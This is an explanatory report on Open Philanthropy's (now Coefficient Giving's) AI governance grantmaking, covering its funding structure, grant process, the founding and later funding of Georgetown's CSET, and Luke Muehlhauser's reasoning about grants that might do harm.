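# Open Philanthropy's grants for AI governance and policy

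## Who gives the money and what it is for

Open Philanthropy is a philanthropic funder and adviser based in San Francisco. It looks for causes where money might do an unusual amount of good, investigates possible grantees and recommends grants to its donors. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving on November 18, 2025, as announced in *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving* (Coefficient Giving, 2025). AI governance is one of more than a dozen causes it has funded. Others include malaria, lead poisoning, farm animal welfare, housing policy and pandemic preparedness. Its funding across all causes has totaled over $5 billion since 2014, including more than $1 billion in 2025, according to its spring 2026 hiring notice, *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risks).

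Most of the money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. They give through their foundation, Good Ventures, which has no staff of its own. In *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, a 2026 interview with Stanford's Center on Philanthropy and Civil Society, Tuna said the couple had always wanted other donors to use the same research and recommendations. Those donors gave more than $100 million in 2024 and more than $200 million in 2025, which would be roughly a fifth of the 2025 total. Both figures cover all causes, with no separate amount for AI governance. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* says that a strong application for AI governance money might be funded by Good Ventures or by any of more than 20 other philanthropists.

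### From recommendation to payment

The people who choose the grants work for different legal entities from the ones that pay them. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*, staff who investigate and recommend grants typically work at Coefficient Giving LLC, a company, and researchers at a separate nonprofit, Coefficient Giving Research. The payment comes from elsewhere:

- Coefficient Giving Advisors, Inc., a public charity;
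- donor-advised funds, which are accounts at an outside charity (a donor gives the money up, takes the tax deduction and then advises the charity on where to send it);
- the Good Ventures Foundation;
- the Coefficient Giving Action Fund, a 501(c)(4) organization, the type of US nonprofit that may lobby without a fixed limit.

Tuna chairs the board of the LLC. The other members are Moskovitz, chief executive Alexander Berger, and Elie Hassenfeld, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Tuna and Moskovitz, the main donors, therefore hold half the seats on the board of the organization that advises them.

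Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes five usual stages. An investigator talks to a possible grantee and writes a short note for senior colleagues. If they agree, a full investigation follows, which typically lasts one to three months and takes about 20 hours of the grantee's time. It covers the planned work, the case for it, the likely obstacles and what the grantee would do with grants of different sizes. The investigator then argues for the grant in a longer write-up, and senior leadership generally decides within a week or two. The recommendation goes to the paying entity only after this "conditional approval", and that entity does legal checks and formally approves the grant. After the grant is paid, the investigator checks in, commonly every six months, and a grantee that is eligible for renewal goes through another investigation.

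The paying entity has the legal authority to make the final decision on a grant, but it almost never refuses one. More than 99.5% of conditionally approved grants have gone through, and most of the exceptions were grants that the grantee asked to cancel or postpone. In practice, then, program staff and their superiors decide which grants are made. Certain senior staff also have a small pool of money for "discretionary" grants, which skip the standard approval.

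The choice of payer affects the grantee. A US charity may have to show that it draws enough support from the public to keep its status as a public charity. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* explains that grants from its donor-advised funds count toward that test, while grants from the Good Ventures Foundation and the Action Fund do not. The choice also makes the money harder to trace, because a think tank's list of donors may name the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which houses one of the donor-advised funds, when Open Philanthropy made the decision. The funder does not insist on credit in research papers and leaves acknowledgment to the grantee and the norms of the field.

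### AI governance, in research and in practice

Luke Muehlhauser, who leads the grantmaking, set out Open Philanthropy's working definition of AI governance in 2020 in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*. It covers all the norms, policies, laws, processes, politics and institutions that will shape how the development and use of AI affects society. The definition explicitly extends beyond governments, so it includes a company's internal rule about when to stop training a model as well as a treaty.

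Muehlhauser divided the work into governance research and governance "practice and influence". The research, such as a study of the semiconductor supply chain, is meant to find out what good and effective governance would be. The second kind, such as a seminar on AI for congressional staff, is meant to make companies, governments and others more likely to put good ideas into effect. The 2026 hiring notice keeps the division, though Coefficient Giving now calls the second kind "policy and practice".

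The division describes purposes better than it sorts grantees. A think tank serves both purposes if it works out a reporting rule for AI companies and then briefs Senate staff on it, perhaps on the same grant. Muehlhauser's "influence" is much broader than lobbying as US tax law defines it. It includes training officials and advising companies, neither of which has to involve a position on a bill.

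### Transformative AI

Open Philanthropy narrowed this very broad field with a second term. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI, roughly, as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. Holden Karnofsky, later the organization's chief executive, thought this left too much to judgment and added a more detailed version. Under it, AI is transformative if it meets at least one of these conditions:

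- AI systems could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that people come to credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- AI systems could perform, unaided and at a cost similar to that of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of all wages.
- A technology with AI at its center, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition itself.

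Neither version strictly implies the other, and Karnofsky admitted that even the longer one was far from precise. Both measure an AI system by its effects or by the work it could do, not by whether it resembles a human mind. The term is therefore looser than "artificial general intelligence", which usually means a machine that can do any intellectual task a human can, and looser still than "superintelligence", which means an intellect far beyond humans in nearly every domain. A system could transform the world with only a handful of abilities. In an extreme case from Muehlhauser's 2020 post, narrow systems automate parts of nuclear command in the United States and Russia, and so become the primary cause of an unintended large-scale nuclear war.

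In Open Philanthropy's experience, most people who encountered its definition of "transformative AI" misread it. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser blamed talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to a much smaller change. To show the intended scale, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. The change that followed the first industrial revolution is far larger than any other on the charts, including those from the Black Death and both world wars.

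The term decides what gets funded. The request for proposals ruled out governance work without likely major relevance to global catastrophic risks from AI. A project on copyright or on biased hiring software would have had trouble qualifying, whatever its merits. Berger and Oehlsen, in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, went further in 2025: they called themselves typically skeptical of regulation that would do little about the worst risks, and often found proposals aimed at smaller harms too restrictive. (Emily Oehlsen helps lead the division that houses the AI teams.)

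Muehlhauser was willing to fund work whether or not the grantee had any interest in transformative AI, as long as the work had a decent chance of improving the eventual outcome. He expected much of it to deal with immediate and tractable questions. A good deal of work that looks like ordinary technology policy can therefore qualify, and readers often cannot tell from a grant's title alone why the funder made it.

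### The team

Muehlhauser joined the organization in 2015 as a research analyst. He had previously been executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, according to Coefficient Giving's profile *Luke Muehlhauser*. Another hiring notice, Coefficient Giving's *Policy Advisor/Senior Policy Advisor, AI Governance and Policy*, listed eleven people on his AI Governance and Policy team in late 2025 and gave a target of hundreds of millions of dollars in grants a year over the coming years.

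The eleven-person team directed more than $140 million in 2025, or nearly $13 million per member. The amount per grantmaker was higher, since the team presumably included people in other roles. Both notices describe staff time as the main constraint, and the one from spring 2026 says the division is shorter on people than on funding. So the team has an obvious reason to prefer large grants and grantees it already knows, since either saves hours of investigation.

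The $140 million is the best available figure for AI governance, but the line between governance and other AI grants is unclear. The governance team is one of several that share a fund called Navigating Transformative AI. The others fund technical safety research, "capacity building" (mainly training and recruiting people) and special projects that would matter most if transformative AI came soon. A fellowship that places young researchers in policy jobs could plausibly be funded from the capacity-building budget and left out of the governance total. The teams' responsibilities changed again in July 2026, when Coefficient Giving moved US AI policy to a new team under Caleb Watney. Muehlhauser's team became AI Governance and International Policy, according to Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026).

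### Kinds of grant

A grantee may spend a general support grant as it chooses. A project grant pays for a specified piece of work, and the grantee must return any money it has not spent or committed by the end date unless it gets an extension. Coefficient Giving sets a higher bar for general support because it is judging a whole organization. In its request for proposals, it told applicants that it looks for a proven record and expects future plans to stay close to past successes. A project grant is a better fit for an organization that wants to try something new.

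One of the larger general support grants went in 2025 to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that works on AI standards, international governance and the control of computing power. The grant was $11,510,081 over two years, according to a surviving copy of the entry in Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*. Nobody can trace general support to particular reports, so Open Philanthropy helps to make possible whatever the institute publishes, good or bad. Project grants can be linked more closely to specific work, though the grantee may have done that work anyway with someone else's money.

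Open Philanthropy also uses contracts, which buy a specified service or product for it rather than supporting the recipient's own work, as a grant does. Some of these contracts are "grant-like", for instance when it pays for research that anyone may read.

Coefficient Giving also recommends investments in for-profit companies, which can give a funder of AI policy a stake in the companies that policy would govern. In October 2026, it announced that any equity from its impact investments in AI and biosecurity companies would from then on go directly to the Against Malaria Foundation.

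### The public grants database

Much of what outsiders know about this grantmaking comes from the funder's own website, which has a grants database for each fund. Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants* says the entries cover the vast majority of the grants each fund has ever made, which is more than many private donors disclose. Several of the gaps affect policy work more than work such as providing malaria nets.

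Open Philanthropy leaves a grant out of its database when publication could endanger a grantee's safety or privacy, or make the work much less effective. It specifically mentions sensitive political or legal environments, and says such omissions are rare. But they are more likely in governance than in most fields, and outsiders can't count them, so any total from the database is a minimum.

Timing is a smaller problem. Entries usually appear within a few months of the grant, or later if the grantee wants to announce it first, so the most recent months always show fewer grants than were made. Some entries combine several similar grants and others are contracts, so the number of entries doesn't exactly match the number of grants. Multi-year awards also distort annual totals. The total for grants awarded in 2025 includes all $11.5 million of the think tank's money, although it was meant to last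 two years.

From 2012 to mid-2025, most grants also had a page with a short summary. The communications staff drafted it and the investigator who had handled the grant approved it, according to Open Philanthropy's *Our Process for Publishing Grant Pages*. The investigator could then send the text to the grantee, who sometimes suggested corrections. The pages are good evidence of the reasons the funder was willing to give publicly, but poor evidence of results, and they leave out proposals it turned down. The funder also collects little written evidence of results, because by default it asks grantees for no formal reports and relies on calls and short forms.

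The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, an outside digest from 2026, counted 226 AI safety grants in 2025, worth about $400 million, in the public entries of two funds. It noted that the nonpublic total was unknown. Dividing the governance team's $140 million by this $400 million does not give governance's share of the funding, because the two figures cover different sets of grants. The $140 million is the organization's own total for a single team and may include unpublished grants, while the $400 million covers only published entries and combines governance with technical research.

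### Four periods

Grantmaking has changed a great deal as AI has improved and governments have taken an interest, though the 2016 and 2020 definitions that guide it have changed little. The grants fall roughly into four periods.

| Years | Circumstances | Main direction of the grants |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2019 | Few other philanthropists in the field | First policy grants, then $55 million to found Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology |
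| 2020–2021 | Few people in AI governance share the focus on transformative AI | Research and training, while the funder is unsure which policies would help |
| 2022–2024 | ChatGPT appears in late 2022; governments give AI more priority | Established Washington think tanks and new policy organizations |
| 2025–2026 | More donors join; staff time is the main constraint | An open call for proposals, a search for founders and a separate US policy team |

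## The first policy grants and the founding of CSET, 2015 to 2019

From 2015 to the end of 2018, Open Philanthropy made 18 grants at least partly in the hope of improving AI governance. Muehlhauser listed them in a footnote to his 2020 post and guessed how much of each had supported governance rather than the grantee's other work. By his guesses, seven were almost entirely for governance and seven were mostly for other work. Four of the latter went to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology.

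Four of the governance grants funded academics, such as the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who was first at Yale and then at Oxford. The other three went to organizations in Washington. Two of those supported Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defense think tank. In August 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended $260,000 so that Danzig could finish a manuscript on risks from advanced technology, hold a workshop and give about four speeches to military and intelligence officials. It broadly agreed with him that the national security community should think harder about accidents, and it expected officials to listen to someone with his experience. Danzig turned the manuscript into a report, *Technology Roulette*. In 2018, Open Philanthropy added $400,352 so that he could present its ideas to more US officials and to security leaders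 abroad.

The remaining Washington grant, also from 2018, was $400,000 over two years for in-depth AI policy seminars at the Wilson Center, a nonpartisan policy forum. Open Philanthropy hoped the seminars would inform decisions in the capital. It also hoped to find experts who could become influential there and to strengthen their position.

The funder evidently liked the results, because it continued to support the seminars. Good Ventures' *Wilson Center — AI Policy Seminar Series (February 2020)* records another $368,440 over two years, and Good Ventures' *Wilson Center — AI Policy Seminar Series (June 2020)* records $496,540 for additional seminars. After another grant in April 2021, Open Philanthropy recommended $2,023,322 over two years, about five times the original grant, for the center's AI policy training program for congressional staff and other policymakers.

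Open Philanthropy was still making very small policy grants well over a year after the founding of CSET. It recommended a $24,350 planning grant to CNAS to explore possible projects in AI governance, and Good Ventures' *Grants Database* dates the grant to October 2020. CNAS also received $116,744 that month for projects on AI and security. A planning grant is a cheap way to find out whether an organization has an idea worth more money.

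### The case for a $55 million think tank

The three Washington grants made before 2019 totaled just over $1 million. Open Philanthropy then gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* gives January 2019 as the award date. Georgetown announced the center on February 28, and Muehlhauser (2019), who had investigated the grant, reported the announcement the same day in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*.

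Open Philanthropy published an unusually long explanation of its reasoning. It predicted that people would increasingly demand government action if AI kept advancing quickly, and that major funding decisions or new regulations could greatly change both the benefits and the risks of the technology. It wanted policymakers to have good information and advice when those decisions arose, because which actions would help depended on details that were hard to foresee in 2019.

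This argument is attractive because Open Philanthropy could pay for advisers before it knew what they should advise. In 2020 it still had no concrete list of nearer-term policy aims that it thought would improve the outcome of transformative AI.

Open Philanthropy also thought that the national security and foreign policy officials who would receive the advice often focused too much on technological superiority, which is not the same as security. A country with better AI than all its rivals can still suffer a catastrophic accident with its own systems. It can also suffer from what Danzig called emergent effects, which arise from how rivals react to one another. Open Philanthropy's examples were arms races and "use it or lose it" first strikes, in which a country attacks because it fears losing its weapons if it waits. A single-minded effort to stay ahead could make these dangers much worse.

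Open Philanthropy cited *Technology Roulette* for this diagnosis, a report its grant had allowed Danzig to produce. Danzig had a draft before the grant, so his opinion didn't come from the funding. But Open Philanthropy had supported him largely because it already agreed with him, so his report is weaker evidence for the diagnosis than a similar finding by someone it had not chosen.

CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, had been Assistant Director of National Intelligence and had run the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the US intelligence community's research organization. He sat on the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created in 2018. He had also worked in global health for many years. Open Philanthropy believed that he broadly shared its interest in cost-effective ways of doing as much good as possible, and thought nobody else combined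 these qualities to the same degree.

Open Philanthropy concluded that this was the best chance it expected to have for some time to fill one of the most important gaps it knew of in the field. It called the grant "an excellent bet" under its "hits-based" approach, in which a funder accepts many failures to get a few very large successes. The grant was large partly because a new center needs a long commitment. It came to $11 million a year over five years, and Open Philanthropy still gave less each year for AI risks than for global health or scientific research.

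The argument is sensible, but it depends on good advice changing officials' decisions, which is hard to show even in the case that the funder found inspiring. Muehlhauser opened his 2020 post with the Nunn-Lugar Act of 1991, which paid for dismantling nuclear weapons in the former Soviet Union. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations had funded a task force on the danger, and Ash Carter, later US Secretary of Defense, presented its report to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Nunn recalled its "astounding effect". By 2013 the program had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. But in a footnote Muehlhauser quotes Carter and William Perry, who wrote that the senators and their staff were already working on a similar scheme when Carter briefed them. Carter then helped draft the legislation. The foundations may well have improved the law or sped it up, but it's hard to say how much of it they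 caused.

### Why Georgetown, and why former intelligence officials

Open Philanthropy believed the problem lay in how security agencies thought, which largely explains why it chose advisers those agencies would believe. It had asked leaders in defense, intelligence and policymaking about Matheny, and concluded that they respected him and thought him well informed. Several of his colleagues had similar backgrounds. Dewey Murdick had worked at IARPA and the Department of Homeland Security, William Hannas had analyzed Chinese science and technology at the CIA, and Michael Sulmeyer had directed plans and operations for cyber policy at the Pentagon. The much smaller grants for Danzig had followed the same logic.

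Georgetown University said it had won the center over several other top-25 universities because of its role in Washington policy circles and its commitment to the ethics of policy. Matheny pointed to its students, faculty and alumni, many of whom work directly in policy. He said demand for analysis of AI policy had "grown much faster than the supply". A university can train analysts as well as employ them, and one of CSET's main goals was to prepare staff, students and faculty for important policy jobs.

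Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, noted in its write-up, *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, that CSET had a short track record. But it was somewhat reassured by Matheny's past successes, the partnership with Georgetown and Open Philanthropy's recommendation. That recommendation therefore served as evidence for other donors, so their support was not a fully independent judgment of the center.

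CSET was also designed to have long-term funding. Murdick said in a 2021 CSET announcement that the center's funding was unique among think tanks because it let researchers choose the most important topics without being tied to short-term project deliverables. A think tank funded by project grants has much less freedom to spend a year building a dataset before anyone asks for it.

Insiders may bring the agencies' assumptions with them, and CSET's work since then gives some support to this worry. According to CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), its first spring symposium was titled *How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition*, and its governance team testified to Congress on protecting American advantages over China in frontier AI. This is close to the preoccupation with superiority that Open Philanthropy wanted to correct. But CSET has also published a series on basic concepts in AI safety,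 and in 2025 it held a workshop on the automation of AI research, which it thought policymakers were largely ignoring. A Washington think tank would probably struggle to get policymakers to listen about AI accidents if it had nothing to offer on China.

### Helen Toner's move from funder to grantee

Helen Toner, CSET's first director of strategy, had been a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, where she advised officials and fellow grantmakers on AI and investigated the first Danzig grant. She then lived in Beijing and studied Chinese AI as a research affiliate of Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI, whose work Open Philanthropy also funded. After that, she joined CSET's founding team.

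Open Philanthropy disclosed Toner's earlier job there on the grant page, and someone else investigated the grant. Still, it was giving $55 million to a center with a former colleague among its leaders, so its later approval of CSET carries less weight as an outside assessment. Such ties were hard to avoid in a field with so few people. Toner also knew what Open Philanthropy cared about, which gave it less reason to fear that a center full of security specialists would lose interest in the long-term risks.

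At CSET, Toner returned to grantmaking, running the Foundational Research Grants program, which pays for technical work on questions such as how to make sure general-purpose AI systems operate as intended. In 2024, one grantee, the nonprofit OpenMined, arranged a test in which the British government could examine a model from the AI company Anthropic without compromising the company's intellectual property. Some of the money for CSET may therefore have gone on to other organizations, which would be easy to miss in Open Philanthropy's own records.

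### The reservations, and how they turned out

Open Philanthropy listed four reservations about the grant. The most basic was that it might be too early to give useful advice, because the risks and benefits of advanced AI were speculative and poorly understood. CSET largely avoided this problem by working on current issues, where officials could use its advice at once. In *Helen Toner on security and emerging technology*, an interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Toner argued that immigration was the main policy area that AI advances should affect at the time, and that talk of an AI arms race was premature. CSET's early research on AI chips also dealt with an existing industry. It is less clear how much of this work bears on transformative AI, which was the reason for the grant.

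Open Philanthropy also worried that heavy government involvement in AI, and regulation in particular, could come too soon and do harm. CSET might cause this simply by drawing attention to the subject, though Open Philanthropy trusted it to share the concern and communicate carefully. A year later, when Open Philanthropy renewed its support for the Wilson Center seminars, it counted their potential to draw attention to AI policy in Washington as a benefit. Both positions are defensible, but they are in tension, because an organization that draws attention to an issue has little control over what politicians then do about it.

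The main laws and rules that CSET says it helped to inform in its first years were the chip subsidies in the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act and the limits on China's access to chipmaking technology. Neither imposed the kind of rules on American AI developers that "premature regulation" suggests. Export controls are still heavy government involvement, however, so the fear cannot be called groundless.

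Open Philanthropy also had a reservation about Matheny himself. His leadership was a substantial part of the case for the grant, and Open Philanthropy wrote that if he left it "would need to reconsider" its support for CSET's future plans. He left within three years. He went on to lead work on technology and national security at the White House and later became president of the RAND Corporation, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Synthetic biotech, DARPA for intelligence and AI regulation*. Murdick was running CSET by August 2021, when Open Philanthropy greatly increased its support with more than two years of the original five still to run.

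Matheny's departure for the White House was arguably a success for the grant as well as a loss for the center, because Open Philanthropy wanted well-advised policymakers and one of CSET's goals was to prepare people for government. Other former staff had joined the National Security Council, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and Congress by 2021. These moves show that the institutions Open Philanthropy wanted to reach were willing to hire the center's people, but they don't prove that CSET improved anyone's decisions. Matheny, at least, could have had a senior government job without CSET.

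The last reservation was that new organizations run into unexpected problems. If CSET had any, they didn't stop it from growing very quickly.

### Growth and the 2021 renewal

By August 2021, CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had published more than 120 reports. Murdick told the university's student newspaper, The Hoya, that more than 70 Georgetown students had worked on the reports as research assistants. He described the original grant as "basically a risk" and the new money as validation. In a review of its first five years, CSET (2023) reported that it had 63 full-time staff, up from two at the start, and had published more than 250 reports. It had also translated 510 foreign-language documents, mostly Chinese, and made 192 of them publicly available online.

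CSET reported more than 600 "engagements with decision-makers" in 2023, but this appears to be the sum of over 300 briefings, over 300 media interviews or quotations, and eight testimonies, which would mean that about half were with journalists. Its "100+" analyses that year seem to include blog posts and translations as well as about 50 reports. Even on the stricter count, this is a lot of work for a young think tank. CSET's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) gives similar figures for 2024, with over 80 pieces of analysis and hundreds of briefings for officials and industry leaders.

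The reported figures for the 2021 renewal don't quite agree. CSET announced that Open Philanthropy had added $42 million, bringing the center's total funding for 2019 to 2025 to more than $100 million. But the $55 million founding grant and the $42 million add up to only $97 million, and Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* lists the August grant as $38,920,000 over three years. A separate grant in January 2021 probably accounts for much of the gap. By 2023 CSET listed Open Philanthropy's funding alone at over $100 million, which would require at least $6 million beyond the founding grant and the August renewal.

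The renewal was for general support, although Open Philanthropy particularly had the work on security and AI in mind. General support fits Murdick's account of researchers who were free to follow important questions. The renewal also left the center very dependent on one donor. The other supporters it listed in 2023 included the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, the Musk Foundation and the NobleReach Foundation, each in the $1 million to $6 million range. Even if every other donor on the list had given the maximum for its range, Open Philanthropy would have supplied about four-fifths of the total. Murdick wrote that CSET would diversify its funding in 2024.

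### Money and leadership since 2025

CSET's list of gifts made in 2025 includes neither Open Philanthropy nor Coefficient Giving. The largest donors were Craig Falls and Google.org, Google's charitable arm, which each gave at least $1 million. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, gave between $100,000 and $1 million, as did the Hewlett, Smith Richardson and NobleReach foundations. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* lists an earlier grant of $275,000 over 12 months, from October 2024. Apple, the defense contractor Leidos, the chip company Nvidia and Danzig gave smaller amounts. Danzig's work had been among Open Philanthropy's first investments in the field.

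CSET may still have been spending Open Philanthropy's money throughout 2025, although the funder's name is missing from that year's list, because the 2021 renewal was supposed to last through 2025. Funding had averaged roughly $15 million a year since 2019, and the list doesn't show whether the new donors have filled the gap because its top band has no upper limit. In September 2026, CSET's *Funding Policy* still listed Open Philanthropy, under its old name, as the only donor above $10 million. That list also covers earlier years, and it doesn't show whether the funder has given anything since it became Coefficient Giving.

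Having more donors makes CSET less vulnerable to one foundation changing its mind, but several of the new donors sell the technology it studies. Google develops AI models, and Nvidia's sales to China are restricted by US export controls, which CSET regularly researches. Nvidia's gift was under $15,000, too little to matter much to the budget, but Google.org's is a more serious concern. CSET says its own staff and policymakers' questions determine its research agenda, and it requires employees to disclose outside interests. It also says it neither lobbies nor advocates for policies, though its publications may assess which actions would promote security.

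Murdick left in 2025, and Toner became interim executive director on September 2, according to CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director*. She was still interim when she testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee on April 22, 2026, according to CSET's *Helen Toner*, but by July she had become executive director. Cara LaPointe joined as director of analysis in the fall of 2025. That October, CSET created an advisory board with six founding members, including Alan Estevez, a former Under Secretary of Commerce.

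CSET, which Toner leads, is probably smaller than it was in 2023, when it had 63 full-time staff. In July 2026, its *Our Team* page listed about 50 people, excluding non-resident fellows and affiliates. After a strategic review, Toner chose to put more effort into the American and Chinese technology industries, the use of AI in national security, a project to draw insights from scientific data, and the security and governance of the most advanced AI.

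## Paying for research while unsure which policies would help, 2020 to 2021

While CSET was growing, Muehlhauser had to decide what else to fund. He doubted he could tell good AI policies from harmful ones, so most of the grants paid for research, training and advice. He explained this reasoning in his 2020 post, and more bluntly in a personal essay the next year.

### The Nunn-Lugar comparison

The Nunn-Lugar Act, Muehlhauser's opening example, responded to a danger that was easy to see. When the Soviet Union began to break up in 1991, it had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons, over 600 metric tons of fissile material and more than a million people working at nuclear facilities. Ash Carter's foundation-funded report warned what could happen if even one hundredth of one percent of the weapons, or about three, fell into the wrong hands.

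Nunn recalled that he and Lugar built a consensus among senators within three to four weeks of Carter's briefing. The foundations had needed much longer to get into a position to help. Carnegie Corporation of New York (2012) dates its Avoiding Nuclear War program to 1983, the year after David Hamburg became the corporation's president. Hamburg later arranged the meeting between Carter and the two senators.

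Open Philanthropy's *Nunn-Lugar Report* says that Nunn might have passed a similar bill without Carter's study, but "almost undoubtedly not as fast". If this is right, the foundations' money mostly helped the bill pass sooner. That mattered a great deal in 1991, because a delay might have left some nuclear material unsecured.

Muehlhauser explained in a footnote that he meant the Act only as an example of technology governance greatly reducing a catastrophic risk. He was not claiming that the dangers of AI resemble those of loose nuclear weapons, or that aggressive arms control for AI should be an urgent priority. He also accepted that Open Philanthropy might never fund anything in AI governance with as much impact.

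The program unsettled some people used to Cold War thinking, as Barack Obama later wrote, but its aim was easy to defend because fewer unguarded warheads would make almost everyone safer. Muehlhauser could name few goals in AI policy with such a clear benefit.

### When success might do harm

An intermediate goal is a nearer-term aim, such as a licensing law, that someone pursues because it may improve the eventual outcome of transformative AI. Funders usually worry about whether they can achieve such a goal. Muehlhauser also worried about whether achieving it would have a positive or negative effect on society in the long run, which he called "sign uncertainty".

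One of his examples was tighter regulation of AI in the United States and Europe. It might reduce catastrophic risks directly, but it might also increase them by giving an advantage to developers in countries that typically have lower safety standards and cooperate less.

His other example was speeding up AI development in general. Faster economic growth might make politics less of a fight over fixed resources, and so make cooperation easier. But faster development would leave less time to build and test the technical safeguards and institutions that transformative AI would need.

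People can doubt the value of regulation without worrying about foreign competitors. Barnett argued in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* that societies overregulate most technologies anyway, so people who push for more AI regulation will probably overshoot. This argument assumes that AI is like earlier technologies, so people who expect it to be far more dangerous have less reason to accept the argument.

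### The arithmetic of a possible harm

Muehlhauser illustrated the effect with a hypothetical $1 million grant that has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit and a 60% chance of doing almost nothing. Its expected value, the average result over many such grants, is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, so each expected unit costs $25,000.

Now suppose the grant also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, which leaves a 40% chance of no effect. The expected value falls by half, to (0.4 × 100) − (0.2 × 100) = 20 units, at $50,000 per unit, even though the grant is still twice as likely to do good as harm.

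The value falls further as the chances of benefit and harm get closer together. The last row of this table adds a third case to Muehlhauser's two, with a 25% chance of benefit and a 15% chance of harm.

| Chance of 100 units of benefit | Chance of no effect | Chance of 100 units of harm | Expected value | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 0% | 40 units | $25,000 |
| 40% | 40% | 20% | 20 units | $50,000 |
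| 25% | 60% | 15% | 10 units | $100,000 |

In all three cases, the cost per unit is $10,000 divided by the difference between the chance of benefit and the chance of harm. When the two chances are equal, the expected value is zero regardless of the size of the grant.

Muehlhauser acknowledged that this is normal cost-benefit analysis. It matters especially for hits-based giving, which can succeed even when many grants achieve nothing. A harmful grant is worse for the overall result than one that achieves nothing, because it offsets some of the successes.

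A funder also needs a maximum price per unit before it can use these calculations to refuse a grant. Open Philanthropy was still working out what maximum to use for grants aimed at the long-term future. Muehlhauser's probabilities were also only illustrations, and he gave no such estimates for any real grant. The calculations explain his caution, but outsiders can't use them to check his decisions.

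The same arithmetic shows why research looked attractive. For the grant with a 40% chance of benefit and a 20% chance of harm, a study that revealed the harmful cases in advance would let the funder turn the grant down in those cases. The expected value would return from 20 units to 40, so the study would be worth up to 20 units, as much as the grant itself. With chances of 25% and 15%, a perfect study would raise the value from 10 units to 25, so the study would be worth 15 units and the grant alone only 10. These figures assume that a study can identify the harmful cases, which turned out to be difficult.

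### Four kinds of work

Muehlhauser described four kinds of work that Open Philanthropy tended to fund as a result. One was research into how AI might develop, which of its abilities could transform the world, and which intermediate goals would help. The grantees included Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which received $450,000 in May 2020, according to Good Ventures' *Centre for the Governance of AI — General Support*.

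Open Philanthropy also paid for research and advocacy on the few goals that Muehlhauser did trust. His main example was assurance, meaning good grounds for confidence that an AI system will behave as intended. In February 2020, Open Philanthropy recommended a $540,000 contract with WestExec, a Washington consulting firm (*WestExec — Report on Assurance in Machine Learning Systems*). WestExec was to produce and distribute a report on how the Defense Department could improve its testing of deep learning systems, the type of AI behind most of the field's recent advances.

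Open Philanthropy recommended two much smaller grants to support the researcher Andrew Lohn. One was $15,000 for a paper on the robustness of machine learning models in systems where failures can endanger people. The other was a $30,751 planning grant to RAND so that Lohn could explore the state of assurance methods.

Assurance was a sensible choice for a funder worried about doing harm, because better testing seems unlikely to cause a catastrophe. But an army that can certify its AI systems may use them sooner and in more dangerous roles. Muehlhauser also wanted people to understand how difficult high assurance is, which would tend to slow the military's use of AI. A grant that improved the tests without spreading that message would therefore be riskier than it seems.

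Open Philanthropy also paid to build the field, supporting people who wanted to work on transformative AI and the institutions, professional networks and credentials that a new field needs. It funded scholarships and renewed its support for 80,000 Hours, though Muehlhauser guessed that less than 35% of the 80,000 Hours grant effectively supported AI governance.

The remaining kind of work was training and advice for governments, companies and others with influence over AI. He gave the work of CSET and the Wilson Center as examples. He particularly wanted advice on subjects likely to matter for transformative AI, such as technology competition between great powers.

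Open Philanthropy kept up its grantmaking despite its uncertainty about policy. Muehlhauser's list has 17 grants for 2020, almost as many as the 18 for 2015 to 2018 combined. He guessed that 14 of the 17 went almost entirely to governance, twice as many as in the earlier four years. The number of grants is a poor measure of the amount of money, and he warned that spending varied greatly from year to year with staff time and available opportunities.

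He listed research, newsletters and seminars that he suspected had improved the odds of a good outcome, some of which had no connection to Open Philanthropy's funding. He presumed that each had helped only very slightly, and that in most cases there was still some doubt about whether it had helped at all.

### The 2021 essay

In July 2021, Muehlhauser posted *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. He gave his own opinions and wrote for readers who already knew about longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a moral priority.

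Muehlhauser said that since about 2015 Open Philanthropy had struggled to find enough good AI governance grants to spend as quickly as it wanted. He estimated that only a few thousand people in the world shared its longtermist aims, based on a survey in which 40% of effective altruists named the long-term future as their top cause. Only some of them had useful skills for AI governance. The vast majority of his team's grants had therefore supported people who, as far as he knew, were not sympathetic to longtermism and might never have heard of it.

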